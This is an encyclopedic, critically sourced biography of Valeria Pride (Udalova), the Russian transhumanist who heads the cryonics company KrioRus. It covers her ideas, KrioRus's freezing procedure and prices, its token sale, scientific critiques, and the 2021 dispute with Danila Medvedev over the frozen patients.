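# Valeria Pride (Udalova): Russian transhumanist and director of the cryonics company KrioRus

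## Pride's path into Russian transhumanism

Valeria Pride is a Russian transhumanist and science writer who heads KrioRus, a company that freezes people after their death in the hope that later medicine will revive them. Her legal name is Valeria Udalova, and "Pride" is the pen name on her popular science articles. She graduated from the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology in 1984 with a specialisation in physics, according to *Valerija Udalova (Pride)*, a profile on the site of Lifeboat Foundation, an American futurist organisation. The profile describes her as a sociologist and futurist, though the only degree it lists is in physics. It also lists her as a member of the coordination council of the Russian Transhumanist Movement (RTD, after its Russian initials).

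Transhumanism is the view that people can and should use technology to go beyond their present biological limits, including death. *Social Practices of Russian Transhumanism* (Polyakova, 2015) quotes a definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped found the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. In it, Bostrom treats the human species as a rather early stage of development and not its end result. Immortalism is the moral claim that death is an evil and that people ought to abolish it.

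By her own account, Pride wanted immortality before she took an interest in the technology. In a March 2026 interview with the cryptocurrency news outlet ForkLog, *Inside Russia's cryonics industry*, she said that at about fifteen she filled a notebook with "Essays on immortality". She calls herself "a natural, genetic immortalist". This sets her apart from most of the Russian transhumanists visited by the photographer Giuseppe Nucci, who told Stone (2018), in *These People Believe Death Is Only Temporary*, that most of them "are just interested in the technology".

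### From seminars to a movement

Pride told ForkLog that in the early 2000s "a group of enthusiasts" started regular seminars on life extension and invited scientists to talk about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and artificial organs. The only colleague she names from those years is Igor Artyukhov, now KrioRus's director of science, who had been storing the brain of the first Russian cryonics patient since 2003. The company grew out of the same seminars.

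Other accounts give more prominence to other people. Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Danila Medvedev* is an admiring profile of a former investment analyst who became Pride's co-author and a co-founder of KrioRus. Medvedev translated the *Transhumanist FAQ*, the movement's basic question-and-answer text, into Russian in 2002, when a Russian search for "transhumanism" produced three results, none of them relevant. A translation followed of *The Prospect of Immortality*, in which the American Robert Ettinger argued for freezing the dead. Lifeboat also credits Medvedev with the RTD's media strategy and says he was among a group of transhumanists who spoke in the Duma, the lower house of parliament, in March 2007. Pride's 2026 account, which ForkLog printed in abridged form, doesn't mention Medvedev; by then the two had fought over the company. A third contributor, D. Ryazanov, built the website Bessmertie.ru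 ("immortality"), with which the RTD began its public teaching, according to *Transhumanism as the Social Movement* (Cheremnykh and Gubanov, 2024).

Sources disagree on when the movement was founded. Cheremnykh and Gubanov say it was founded in 2003 at the Institute of Philosophy of the Russian Academy of Sciences and the Russian Philosophical Society, while Lifeboat Foundation says Medvedev co-founded it in 2004. The movement grew out of seminars, so it could easily have held its first meetings one year and formed a council the next, but this is a guess.

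In the mission statement that Cheremnykh and Gubanov reproduce, the members call transhumanism a new humanist worldview. They affirm the worth of each human life and hold that science makes the unlimited development of a person possible and desirable. They also warn that change is so fast, and uncontrolled "supertechnologies" so dangerous, that people must either act together to build a good future or stand by while humanity perishes.

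Polyakova objects to this tone. Russian transhumanists overuse fear, she writes, and an appeal to fear belongs to advertising and propaganda, even when it is put in scientific language. She concludes that their real aim is attention and money, with science as camouflage. Her criticism about fear fits the mission statement well, but her evidence about motive is mostly publicity, much of it from a rival organisation, Russia 2045, which the businessman Dmitry Itskov launched in 2011. Until then, by her account, the RTD led the field in Russia. The RTD put cryonics first, while Itskov promised to move minds into artificial bodies. *Freeze, die, come to life* (2015), by the anthropologist Anya Bernstein, covers this rivalry over what an immortal person would be made of, as well as the movement's quarrel with the Orthodox Church.

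### Fedorov's common task

In the ForkLog interview, Pride invokes the philosopher Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), a Moscow librarian who gave away his possessions and slept on a trunk. Fedorov wanted society to devote all its science, politics and religion to the "common task" of physically resurrecting everyone who had ever lived and keeping them alive.

*La société vitrifiée. Fiodorov, KrioRus et le Régiment Immortel*, a French student paper from about 2019, reconstructs Fedorov's reasoning: a perfect society built on the pain and death of earlier generations would be worthless, so its builders must first give those generations their lives back. Ordinary reproduction only replaces the old with the new; Fedorov wanted people to remake their ancestors instead. The Earth would not hold them all, so humanity would have to settle other planets. According to New Lines Magazine's *The Russian Ascetic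 Who Reached for Immortality*, he considered this Christian work and believed that only an Orthodox autocrat could direct it. Nobody could be left out: "Not for oneself and not for others, but with everyone and for everyone."

Pride keeps Fedorov's ideas about a duty to the dead and about other planets, but does not mention God or the tsar. It is doubtful, though, that her transhumanism descends from his thought. The movement seems instead to have adopted him as an ancestor. Stone writes that Fedorov's "cosmism", a loose family of Russian thinkers about space and death, turned into transhumanism. But the historian Michael Hagemeister, whom *La société vitrifiée* cites at length, calls Russian cosmism an invented tradition. Some of its supposed members never mentioned abolishing death, and the label dates only from the early 1970s. Medvedev's founding translations were also from English.

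Pride does share Fedorov's dislike of individualism. In November 2017 she spoke at TransVision, a transhumanist conference in Brussels, holding a replica of the Manneken Pis in front of a slide that said she hated it. To her, the city's statue of a urinating boy represented people who eat, mate and relieve themselves wherever they like. According to *La société vitrifiée*, she blamed ambition, envy and greed for transhumanists' failure to help one another, mentioned Itskov and the life-extension campaigner Mikhail Batin in that connection, and scolded her listeners for caring only about their own projects. About twenty people attended, in a café. The student paper describes the speech as nostalgic for Soviet collectivism, and argues elsewhere that today's transhumanism, unlike Fedorov's, is fundamentally individualist. That is wrong about Pride, though she might well have agreed with it as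 a description of the colleagues she was criticising.

### Two publications of 2008

Her fullest theoretical statement is *The Phenomenon of NBIC Convergence* (Pride and Medvedev, 2008), an article in the Russian journal *Filosofskie nauki*. NBIC convergence is a term that Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge introduced in 2002 for the merging of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. The fields speed one another up. Computers simulate molecular devices, better molecular devices make better computers, and those simulate still more complex devices. Pride and Medvedev combined this loop with Moore's law, which they stated as a doubling of chip capacity every 18 to 24 months, and expected molecular manufacturing, the assembly of objects atom by atom, within 20 to 30 years. They cited expert estimates that a human brain would be fully simulated on a computer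 by 2030–2040.

They then argued that if engineers can build a continuous series of systems from simple nanomachines up to thinking creatures, no sharp line separates the living from the non-living, or the thinking from the programmed. They thought "human" had no sharp boundary either and called it merely a convenient term for a familiar world, giving the example of a person who swaps lungs for gills. They predicted that evolution would change from a blind process into engineering, as people set a goal for their own bodies and minds and worked towards it. Material goods would become so cheap that resources would be practically unlimited, and money and the state might disappear. They also foresaw "digital immortality", the restoration of a person from surviving information, and suggested that people might come to regard someone as more or less alive depending on how much information survives.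 Pride later returned to that idea with a dead friend in mind.

The loop is the weak point, because more computing power does not mean that anyone can build the machine being simulated. A doubling every 18 to 24 months multiplies capacity roughly a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold over twenty years. Yet eighteen years later, Lifeboat Foundation's profile of Medvedev still refers to an "unfinished nanotechnology revolution", and Pride's own cell-repairing nanorobots are still in the future. To their credit, the two authors wrote that nobody could yet tell whether the process would settle into a stable state, go on indefinitely or end in catastrophe.

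Pride's other publication of that year was a 320-page collection with the scholar Andrei Korotayev. Its Russian title is the question of whether new technologies continue human evolution. The book came out of a research centre at the Academy of Sciences' Institute for African Studies. *Technological Prospects*, a 2009 review by A. G. Medvedev (not Pride's co-author of the same surname), describes a set of talks, followed by the discussion of them and an appendix of articles by British scholars and a Russian philosopher. The talks range from the causes of longevity to globalisation and the effects of longer lives on population and environment. The reviewer liked the mixture of disciplines but found some conclusions "declarative", asserted more than argued, and valued the printed debate for that reason.

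The claim about the word "human" alarms critics most. The political theorist Francis Fukuyama called transhumanism the most dangerous idea in the world. Patriarch Kirill, head of the Russian Orthodox Church, said in October 2022 that it would produce a surrogate able to replace the real human being entirely. Cheremnykh and Gubanov answer that such criticism applies only to radical transhumanists, who expect a successor that is no longer human, and not to moderates, who would keep human values even in an artificial body. The 2008 article is closer to the radical position, but it implies that the dispute is misframed, because it holds that there is no fixed human essence to keep or lose. The critics' worry remains even without the idea of an essence, since redesigned beings could still lack love, responsibility and freedom, whether or not they are called human.

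### Her case for living indefinitely

In 2026, Pride made a much plainer case to ForkLog, starting with ordinary medicine. She said people already live far longer than in past centuries. Russians with cancer had begun that year to receive individually designed vaccines under compulsory health insurance, she said, and experimental gene modifications against ageing exist. She concluded that people will soon routinely live to 120, and that by then something new will have arrived, perhaps nanorobots.

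This argument requires only that each treatment keep people alive until the next one, not that a cure for death exist now. For that to continue indefinitely, medicine would have to keep adding at least a year of remaining life for every year that passes. The historical record is poor evidence for that, because much of the rise in average lifespan came from fewer children dying of infections, which lets more people reach old age but does little to lengthen it. A cancer vaccine likewise removes only one cause of death. Her premise is true and supports expecting longer lives, but living to 120 and beyond depends on treatments that don't exist yet.

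Pride answers concerns about inequality with the example of penicillin, once the most expensive drug in the world and now worth pennies. She concedes that advanced gene modification will at first reach only "the middle class and above", and recommends biohacking in the meantime, which she thinks takes study and attention more than wealth. The penicillin analogy is loose, because penicillin is a single molecule that can be mass-produced for every patient, while a personalized vaccine must be designed for each one. Many people would also die waiting for the price of a treatment against death to fall. Her own cancer example suggests a better answer, that public insurance can pay before the market price drops, but she does not develop it. She also does not address the harsher fear, reported by New Lines Magazine, that owners of the technology might prolong working people's lives to keep them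 working.

Pride suggests Mars, the Moon and cylindrical cities in orbit as places to house people if everyone who has died were revived. Roughly a hundred billion people have lived and died, more than ten times the number alive today, but she doesn't calculate the energy and materials needed to house them. Her answer relies instead on the near-unlimited abundance described in the 2008 article. Space may provide enough room if molecular manufacturing works as she and Medvedev hoped, but otherwise listing places doesn't answer the question.

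ForkLog then asked about Hitler. Pride said that transhumanists argue fiercely over dictators, but she believes that "absolutely everyone deserves a second chance". This is the most Fedorovian statement in the interview, and it is consistent with her views, since someone who thinks death is an evil in itself cannot easily accept it as a punishment. Reviving a dictator need not mean returning him to power. Her answer does not address the harder case of a ruler who never dies. In September 2025 a live microphone in Beijing caught Vladimir Putin telling Xi Jinping, through an interpreter, that repeated organ transplants might let people become immortal. Both men were 72.

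This leads to the objection that society would stagnate without death, because the same people would hold the same posts and opinions for ever. Pride replied with a joke: "Well, let the sceptics die first, and we will move on." If anything, this concedes the sceptics' point, since it relies on death to remove people with the wrong opinions. Pride and Medvedev gave more of an answer. They expected increasingly independent individuals to form new communities and norms inside the old structures, and thought people might also learn to manage ethical attitudes directly. But managing attitudes would prevent stagnation only if the people doing it, who would not die either, wanted change.

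## KrioRus and the case for freezing the dead

Pride's argument from medical progress does not cover people who die before the next treatment arrives. Cryonics is meant for them. Her co-founder Danila Medvedev called it "Plan B" in a Bloomberg Businessweek report, which Fight Aging!'s *A Discussion with the KrioRus Founders* (2016) reprints at length.

### Two brains on dry ice

KrioRus started with two brains that had already spent months or years in private flats. One belonged to a wealthy Moscow businessman's father, who died of throat cancer in 2002 at age 60, according to *Frozen Brains Awaiting Their Resurrection Day*, a Moscow Times article from about 2006. It is almost certainly the brain that Pride says Igor Artyukhov had been storing since 2003, because the company then had only one other.

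The other brain was Lidia Fedorenko's. She was a 79-year-old former mathematics teacher from St Petersburg who had a stroke in September 2005 and died a week later. Her grandson Daniil had told her about the Cryonics Institute in Michigan, and she had willed him her brain. She died too suddenly for anyone to send her body to America, so the institute sent its Russian representative, Medvedev, then 25. The shops were shut for the weekend, so the two men couldn't buy the chemicals for treating the body before freezing. They had a morgue employee remove the brain, then packed it in dry ice, at about −78 °C. Daniil kept it in his grandmother's old bedroom for seven months and repacked it every four or five days. Ice crystals formed in the tissue. Medvedev admitted to The Moscow Times that such delays made revival much less likely.

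Both brains then went into a metre-high vat of liquid nitrogen in a former schoolhouse at Alabushevo, outside Moscow. A guard who lived in the building with his family checked on the brains.

This history probably explains why sources give different founding dates. Lifeboat Foundation and Live Forever Club's short company profile, *KrioRus*, both give 2003, presumably counting from the brain in Artyukhov's care. The Moscow Times gives 2005, although its own article describes KrioRus as "still a dream" when Fedorenko died that September. The 2005 date may refer to when members of the Russian Transhumanist Movement decided to start the project. Pride told ForkLog that the group found its first dewar (a vacuum-walled tank for liquid nitrogen), rented a small space and registered the company in 2006, which makes that the best date for KrioRus as a legal entity.

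Pride also said that eight people founded KrioRus. According to RFE/RL's 2017 report *From The Cradle To The Vat, Russia's 'Temporarily Dead' Await Immortality*, Medvedev founded it with eight others, which makes nine. One of the two may have left themselves out of the count.

In 2006 KrioRus's managing director was Alexei Potapov, a 29-year-old former programmer. Pride seems to have taken over in 2009, and she was certainly chief executive by May 2017, when a reporter for Radio Liberty's *Unholy Relics* (2017) met her and Medvedev, then chairman of the board, at the Moscow office.

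### From death to the dewar

KrioRus begins work only after a doctor has pronounced death. Pride says nobody can yet freeze a whole person and thaw them alive, so freezing a living client would kill them, and Russian law would treat that as euthanasia. She says the company can proceed with a signed and paid contract and a written or filmed statement of the client's wishes, but it can still fail to obtain the body. Medvedev told Radio Liberty about a client whose wife obtained his body and had it cremated, hoping for a refund. He said almost anyone can collect a body from a Russian morgue.

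As Pride describes it, the procedure takes about two weeks. Staff cool the body with ice and special solutions to near 0 °C. Meanwhile, surgeons open the circulatory system, wash out the blood and gradually replace it with three solutions of cryoprotectant, a kind of antifreeze. This takes between 4 and 14 hours. The body is then cooled slowly over ten days to −196 °C, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. Staff then put it in a three-metre composite dewar with up to nine others. The bodies are stored head down because the heads would stay cold longest if the nitrogen ran low. Heads and brains, which the company calls "neuropatients", sit in perforated pots at the bottom of the same tanks. The dewars need no electricity, but staff must replace the nitrogen that evaporates, which they did every three weeks in 2017.

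The cryoprotectant is meant to prevent ice, which expands and tears cell membranes. With enough cryoprotectant in the tissue, the liquid thickens as it cools until its molecules can no longer form crystals, and it sets as a glass, a process called vitrification. Pride told ForkLog that KrioRus's solution turns into a solid gel at −32 °C.

The cryoprotectant can't become a glass at −32 °C. M22, a cryoprotectant that American researchers developed for preserving organs, becomes one at about −123 °C, and similar mixtures do so near that temperature. At −32 °C they are still liquid. ForkLog may have dropped a digit from "−132" when it abridged and translated the interview, or Pride may have meant the point at which a weaker solution starts to freeze. The figure makes no difference to storage, since −196 °C is colder than either temperature, but it makes the process look much easier than it is.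 Ice can form anywhere between the freezing point and the glass transition, and a human body takes a long time to cool through that range. Slower cooling requires more cryoprotectant, which Pride acknowledges is toxic to cells.

Cooling past the glass transition can also crack whole organs in the last fifty degrees or so, because different tissues shrink at different rates, according to Cryonics Society's *TODAY* (2026). The article announces a storage system that avoids this by keeping bodies at about −140 °C. The cryonics company Tomorrow.bio was due to present it in September 2026. KrioRus cools its patients to −196 °C. Pride says that nanorobots will repair any microdamage, but a crack through an organ is much larger than that.

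### Patients, prices and tokens

Sources on the company's growth and prices include RFE/RL's report, The Moscow Times' *Brain Freeze*, an article from January 2020, and Pride's own figures.

| Date | People frozen | Whole body | Brain | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 54 | $36,000 | $12,000 | RFE/RL |
| January 2020 | 71 | $36,000 | $15,000 | The Moscow Times |
| March 2026 | 106 | 3.8 million roubles | 1.8 million roubles | ForkLog |

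The 54 patients of 2017 include some in private storage elsewhere, and the 2020 prices are for Russians. The number of patients grew by about six a year in both intervals, though single years vary. Radio Liberty counted five freezings in 2014, nine in 2015 and two in 2016. Medvedev told RFE/RL that he hoped to reach a million a year. Contracts have grown faster than freezings. Lifeboat Foundation's undated profile lists more than 200 contracts when the company had frozen 51 people, and Live Forever Club lists more than 500 when it had frozen 81.

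In October 2026 Artyukhov put the number of frozen people at 109 in Russia, 566 in the United States and 740 worldwide, according to RIA Novosti's *Russia Ranks Second in the World for Cryopreserved Patients* (2026). The headline places the 109 in "Russian cryonics centres" and does not give KrioRus's share. KrioRus probably holds most of them, since Pride had claimed 106 seven months earlier and the usual rate would have added three or four by October.

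In 2006 KrioRus advertised its service for $9,000. By 2017 it was charging $36,000 for a body, while its American competitor Alcor charged $200,000. A whole-body freezing still cost about 47 months of the average Russian salary in January 2020. At the exchange rate in RFE/RL's report, the 2017 prices were roughly 2.1 million roubles for a body and 0.7 million for a brain. Since then, without adjusting for inflation, the rouble price of a body has risen by about 80 per cent and that of a brain has more than doubled. Pride told ForkLog that there is no scientific difference between the options, because growing a new body will one day be routine. She said people choose the whole body for psychological reasons, and some relatives pay extra to put on a special suit and look at it through glass.

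KrioRus is a small business, with turnover of about $250,000 in 2017. That year it raised $14 million, 56 times as much, by selling a cryptocurrency token called CRYO, according to Protos' *Ex-boss of Russian cryonics firm behind $14M ICO allegedly flees*. The company planned to spend the money on a facility in Switzerland, a large storage and research centre in Russia, reversible freezing of organs, and technology for sending astronauts into deep space. Tokens cost a dollar each, and buyers could exchange 32,400 of them for a whole-body freezing or 13,500 for a brain. Both prices were 10% below the dollar prices of January 2020, so the tokens in effect gave clients a discount. Protos later found that customers could no longer buy tokens or book services through the website. It was not known how many people had redeemed their tokens, and Protos does not say how the company spent the proceeds.

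### What the contract covers

When asked whether the fee was a single payment, Pride said the contract "covers both storage and future revival". Protos reports that KrioRus commits to doing everything it can to revive people if the technology appears, but makes clear that it promises nothing. Pride told The Moscow Times in 2020 that such technology was likely but not guaranteed.

The statements are compatible if "covers" means that the company agrees to attempt revival. But Pride conceded in the same answer that revival will be expensive and that the initial fee won't pay for it. She said that the company forms an additional trust fund for this from property, businesses and other assets that clients leave to it. This is a change from 2017, when Medvedev told Radio Liberty that clients regularly asked to bequeath their property, but that the scheme, though standard among American companies,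 was legally too complicated for KrioRus. Pride didn't say how large the fund is, and nobody could say how large it should be, since nobody knows what a revival would involve.

### A rat's kidney and a human brain

Revival can work only if freezing preserves whatever makes someone the person they were and a later technology can repair the damage. On the first point, Medvedev relies on the American nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, who holds that freezing does not destroy information. On this view, the tissue needn't be alive or even intact, as long as someone could still work out from it how the neurons were connected. Nobody knows how to reverse vitrification in a person, but according to Fight Aging!, Medvedev treats this as a minor challenge that people can solve later.

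In 2006 the company's evidence was poor. Potapov told The Moscow Times that Americans had frozen dogs for eight hours and revived them. He was probably thinking of experiments in which researchers drained dogs' blood and chilled the animals to a few degrees above freezing, without freezing or vitrifying them.

Twenty years later Pride could point to much better evidence. In a 2023 study, Han and colleagues filled kidneys from male rats with cryoprotectant and iron-oxide nanoparticles, vitrified them and stored them for up to 100 days. Warming is the difficult part, because ice forms if it is too slow and the vitrified organ cracks if it is uneven. The researchers therefore placed each kidney in an alternating magnetic field, which heated the particles and warmed the organ quickly from within. They then washed out the particles and transplanted the kidneys into five rats whose own kidneys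 they had removed. The transplanted kidneys kept the rats alive and recovered full function after working poorly for the first few weeks.

Pride describes this result accurately, and it shows that a whole mammalian organ can survive vitrification. She goes beyond it when she says the method is gradually being adapted for a whole human. A rat's kidney weighs about a gram and a human brain about 1,400, and larger objects cool and warm more slowly. The kidneys were also healthy when surgeons removed them, whereas KrioRus must wait for death and then for access to the body. Cryoprotectants pass poorly from the blood into brain tissue, which can leave parts of it underprotected. The nanoparticles also have to go in before freezing, so the technique can't warm anyone the company froze without them.

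Success is also harder to define for a brain than for a kidney. A kidney works if enough of its cells filter blood, no matter which ones die. A brain might recover its electrical activity but still have lost the connections that held a person's memories. The nearest thing to a test so far is a 2026 experiment in which scientists restored some functions of a mouse's hippocampus, a region needed for forming memories, after cryopreservation. Tyulyubaeva (2026), in *Russia Is Second in the World for Cryopreserved Bodies*, points out that the experiment restored function in nerve tissue but did not revive the animal or its consciousness.

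Pride relies on nanorobots or artificial replacements for dead neurons to make the repairs. The philosopher of science Alexei Grinbaum told Radio Liberty that nanorobots face a fundamental difficulty. He cited the chemist Richard Smalley's "sticky fingers" objection to Eric Drexler, the American engineer who proposed such machines. Smalley argued that at that scale the gripper is made of the same matter as the thing it moves, so it can pick up an atom but can't easily let go. Drexler replied that enzymes already put molecules together precisely without fingers. Enzymes show that molecular machines are possible, but not that anyone can build one to repair a cracked brain at −196 °C. Medvedev accepted that scientists had abandoned Drexler's idea for simpler things such as nanofilms, but he hoped schoolchildren would take it up, starting in the seventh grade with software for assembling virtual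 molecules.

### The critics and Pride's reply

Evgeny Alexandrov, head of the Russian Academy of Sciences' commission on pseudoscience, told the newspaper Izvestia that cryonics was "an exclusively commercial undertaking" without any scientific basis. Calling it exclusively commercial seems unfair to the founders, who have frozen their own relatives and in some cases plan to be frozen themselves. Pride had her dog frozen in 2008. Alexandrov is right about revival, for which there is no evidence, but too sweeping about vitrification, which is ordinary cryobiology. Pride exaggerated in the other direction when she told ForkLog that cryobiologists "already support us". The kidney researchers were trying to build banks of organs for transplant, which does not commit them to cryonics.

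*Expert Explains Whether Frozen People Can Be Resurrected* (Zakharova, 2026) reports a more detailed attack, made in October 2026 by Alexander Karasev, a doctor who specialises in laboratory diagnostics. He said that the people in the tanks are dead, usually from terminal illnesses, and that medicine can't save such people even in the first hours after death. If doctors did restart the heart, they would still face irreversible destruction of nerve tissue, failing proteins, leaking barriers between cells, stiffened organs and altered gut bacteria. Much of this matters only if the old body is to be restarted, which Pride doesn't insist on. A person with a new body would not need the old gut bacteria. The objection about nerve tissue is far more serious, because Pride says the brain is the one organ nobody can replace.

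Pride's director of science, Artyukhov, largely agrees with Karasev about where the difficulty lies. He told interviewers that month that restoring the brain and preserving the personality was the hardest problem and that nerve cells may start to break down before death. Alshevskaya (2026) reports in *Russia Takes Second Place in the World for Cryopreserving Bodies* that he expected particular trouble with Alzheimer's disease and with strokes caused by blocked arteries. He added that some approaches gave hope even for the brain. By this standard Fedorenko's case looks close to hopeless, because she died after a stroke, she received no cryoprotectant, and her brain spent seven months on dry ice. The count of 109 patients includes both her and people whom surgeons perfused within hours.

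Some doctors are less dismissive. In a survey of over 330 American physicians that Monash University researchers published in May 2026, about 28 per cent found it somewhat or very plausible that preservation could allow some form of revival, according to Cryonics Society's *28% of U.S. Physicians Say Brain Revival Possible*. However, nearly half of them worked in primary care, and finding revival plausible does not mean thinking it likely.

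Pride replies that people who are dying now can't wait for the technology of the 22nd century, so "we must save them with the methods available today". On her argument, even a small chance of revival is better than burial or cremation, which offer none. She is right that waiting for proof would be useless to someone who dies this year. But to say "save" is to assume that revival will work, and the same argument would justify any treatment with odds above zero, at any price. Pride also told The Moscow Times that people who freeze a relative go beyond "a nice burial, a photo album" and prove their love even more, which is hard for a grieving family to hear from the person selling the procedure.

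Artyukhov made the same argument more modestly to RFE/RL in 2017, saying he was "very skeptical" but would be no worse off if cryopreservation failed. That is true in his case because KrioRus's co-founders are entitled to cryopreservation for themselves and one other person, but a client today pays 3.8 million roubles to have a whole body preserved.

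## The fight for control of KrioRus and its press coverage

Freezing a body takes about two weeks, but nobody knows how long it must then stay frozen. Throughout that time the patient is legally dead, so they cannot sue, complain or move to another company, and they stay cold only if somebody keeps refilling the nitrogen. In de Carbonnel's *Brain freezer in Russia claims secret of eternal life* (2010), an AFP feature, an investment banker with a KrioRus contract said he would have his mother's brain preserved too, although she was a churchgoer who opposed cryonics, and remarked that "after death that person can't refuse."

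The law gives patients little protection. Pride told ForkLog that they have ordinary death certificates and that the company presents their storage as a long-running scientific experiment. According to Futurism, an American technology site, Russian law doesn't let anyone own another person's body. The tank can have an owner, though, and the company has a contract to look after the patients inside, an arrangement that works as long as everyone agrees who runs the company.

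### The owners fall out

From 2016 KrioRus had eleven registered founders, including Medvedev, Artyukhov and Pride, who was the director. The owners of a Russian limited liability company elect the director and can vote to dismiss them, but between votes the director signs the contracts and controls the property. Alexei Turchin, a Russian transhumanist whose mother's brain KrioRus stored, wrote in 2021 that other owners disliked the way Pride ran the company and tried to remove her by legal means. Tangermann wrote in *Woman Accused of Stealing Cryogenically Preserved Human Bodies*, an article based on a report by the Russian technology site Rusbase, that the quarrel began years earlier, when Medvedev started to criticise how the company handled cryonics.

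In November 2019 Pride registered a new company with herself as its only owner. Turchin says she did it to prevent a hostile takeover by outsiders. Medvedev filed several lawsuits against the new company, arguing that she was trying to seize control of the whole operation. Turchin says she ended up with only part of KrioRus's assets.

Tangermann and Protos both call the new company Open Cryonics. The name is doubtful because Medvedev later commented on the dispute in a Telegram chat called "Open cryonics", which would be surprising if the chat belonged to his rival. The chat may have been neutral, or reporters may have attached the name to the wrong side.

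Around March 2020, Pride moved the neuropatients, including Turchin's mother, to a location she did not disclose. That January, a client named Alexei Voronenkov had told Reuters, in a report that The Moscow Times printed, that he had paid to freeze his mother's brain because "it is the only chance for us to meet in the future". Two years later, Futurism still described the brains' whereabouts as unknown, though relatives may have known more than reporters did. The whole bodies stayed in a building that Medvedev controlled at Semkhoz, near Sergiyev Posad.

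Turchin is the best witness to much of this, but he has a stake in it. Pride had custody of his mother's brain, so he had reason to hope that her side would prove competent. Still, he wrote as events happened, corrected himself as news came in, and reminded readers that each side had its own account of who was to blame.

### 7 September 2021

On 7 September, people working for Pride went to the Semkhoz building to take the large dewars. RealClearHistory's *Russia's Frozen Body Fight* reports that they cut a hole in the metal wall with a torch and that a video shows an attempt to lift the dewars out with a crane. Protos, repeating the Daily Mail's account, reports that they hacked through a fence. Pride had reportedly prepared for three months and had equipment ready to carry the bodies horizontally.

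Police stopped the truck near the building. According to one account, Medvedev's side had called them; according to another, they noticed a strange vehicle trailing vapour. By the next day the police had arrested nobody and the tanks were back at Semkhoz.

Medvedev reported the tanks to the police as stolen. Pride told Rusbase that this was a "false denunciation" and that "we have all the documents of title to the tanks". She gave her side in a 15-minute video on KrioRus's YouTube channel and said she was willing to go to court. She described the removal to Futurism as ordinary business, saying that the existing dewars were almost full, that demand was growing, and that she had moved them as soon as the new building could take them.

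Turchin supports part of Pride's explanation. The old store was in a private house close to other homes, the neighbours were unhappy, and he thought a move was inevitable. But when the bodies were moved months later, he described the new building as still unfinished, so it was probably not ready in September. Pride's explanation also covers only why the tanks had to be moved, not why she cut through the wall, which she presumably did because Medvedev would not have opened the door.

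Her ownership documents are a better answer to the charge of theft, if they show what she says they do. But if they name KrioRus as the owner, they do not settle the original dispute over who could act for KrioRus. They also cannot make anyone the owner of the people in the tanks. Medvedev told the Daily Beast that she was "holding these patients hostage". He also accused her of sending men to his flat to frighten him into giving up control. Pride denied this and suggested that the visitors may have been some of her "fans".

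### Did the bodies stay cold?

Alexei Potapov, whom Protos describes as a KrioRus expert, said that most of the nitrogen had spilled onto the ground. Medvedev told Russian television that Pride had escaped with somebody's brain, but Turchin wrote that she had separated three bodies from the rest and taken them. Nobody has reconciled the two accounts, and neither makes clear what condition the remains were in.

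At first, Turchin reported that both sides agreed the other bodies had stayed at cryogenic temperatures inside the tanks throughout the journey. In his next update, he said that the tanks were leaking, that he had heard nothing about a refill, and that he expected the bodies to be warm within two days. It is unclear from press reports whether anyone refilled the tanks in time.

Futurism concluded that the bodies and brains were probably "essentially slush". It relied on Hans Bozler, a cryogenics expert at the University of Southern California, who told the Daily Beast that deterioration would speed up greatly within minutes of moving the tanks, and compared it to thawing a steak and freezing it again. The comparison applies only if the bodies thawed. Several frozen bodies in a vacuum-walled tank don't thaw in minutes, and while the vacuum holds, they warm slowly even after the liquid has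 gone. A leak in the vacuum would make Turchin's two days far more plausible. Pride had moved the brains long before the September accident, which could not have harmed any that were already elsewhere.

The most important question is whether the tissue warmed past its glass transition, but none of the reports gives a temperature. Bozler thought the question hardly worth asking, since moving the bodies could only damage "something that's already been destroyed". A family that paid for cryonics would disagree and want to see a temperature record for those weeks.

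### Tver, and the question of who owns KrioRus

Pride got the bodies after all in late 2021. Turchin wrote that the police had decided she was the acting director and owned the dewars, and that on that basis she had three large dewars moved to the new building in the Tver region, about 170 km from Moscow. A driver injured a hand on the way in an accident unrelated to the conflict. Medvedev claimed that Pride had damaged the dewars.

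He was otherwise fairly calm about losing them. He wrote that people often ask cryonicists who in the future will want these frozen bodies, and that the dispute showed people were ready to fight for them even now, when most of the public saw no value in them. This is a good joke but a weak argument, because the two sides were also fighting over a business. A future in which rival groups want the same patients enough to drag them across the countryside is also not obviously good for the patients.

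The police decision probably did not settle who owned the company's shares or who was its director, since police decide whether somebody has committed a crime and commercial courts handle those disputes. Turchin's summary also confuses being the company's director with owning its equipment, which a director does not personally own. Futurism confirms that Pride regained the bodies but does not mention the decision, so its contents are known only from Turchin's account.

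In March 2026 Pride told ForkLog that she was "the sole owner of KrioRus" and that "corporate conflicts" were therefore "entirely excluded". She added that all inspections had confirmed that the company had acted lawfully. She did not name the inspections or explain what had happened to the other founders' shares. She may have bought them out, they may have given up, or a court may have ruled in her favour. The simplest explanation, though it is a guess, is that the company she registered in 2019 took over the KrioRus name, in which case she would have been its sole owner from the start.

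Pride's own word is the only evidence for her account of who owns KrioRus. The press accounts of the dispute end before any judgment on Medvedev's lawsuits, and ForkLog mentions none. RIA Novosti called Artyukhov a co-founder and the director of science in October 2026, which is compatible with Pride's account, because a founder need not still hold a share, but does not confirm it. In practice she appears to have won, since she has the building, the name and, as far as anyone has reported, the patients.

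### How the press told it

For years foreign reporters treated Medvedev as the face of KrioRus. De Carbonnel wrote in 2010 that he "runs KrioRus" and did not mention Pride, who had probably been chief executive for a year. RFE/RL opened its 2017 feature with him standing in front of the vats. He was the movement's media strategist, so he may simply have been the one who dealt with journalists.

Pride became more visible around the time of the token sale. Protos quotes her from that period as saying that cryonics supporters were "somewhat conservative" and many were elderly, but that more young people were signing contracts for themselves and their parents. She was the only company representative quoted in Reuters' report on its January 2020 visit.

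In September 2021, the dispute made headlines around the world. Most of the English-language stories retold other outlets' reporting. Rusbase and the Daily Beast had quoted both sides. Tangermann read Rusbase through Google Translate and told readers to be sceptical, because tabloids were covering the story heavily and he had seen no independent confirmation in English. Protos took its version from the Daily Mail. The Medical Republic's *A chilling tale of frozen assets* is a humorous column based on the Daily Beast's story. Most of the later Futurism article comes from the Daily Beast too, but Futurism also put questions to Pride and printed her answers.

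The story became less accurate as it was retold. Jewish World Review's *New World Order* (2021), which condenses an article from Slate, says that Pride and Medvedev were fighting over 81 bodies, all stored at his facility. But 81 was the company's total, including the brains that Pride had already removed. The Daily Beast counted 50 brains and 26 bodies, so only about a third of the patients could have been at Semkhoz.

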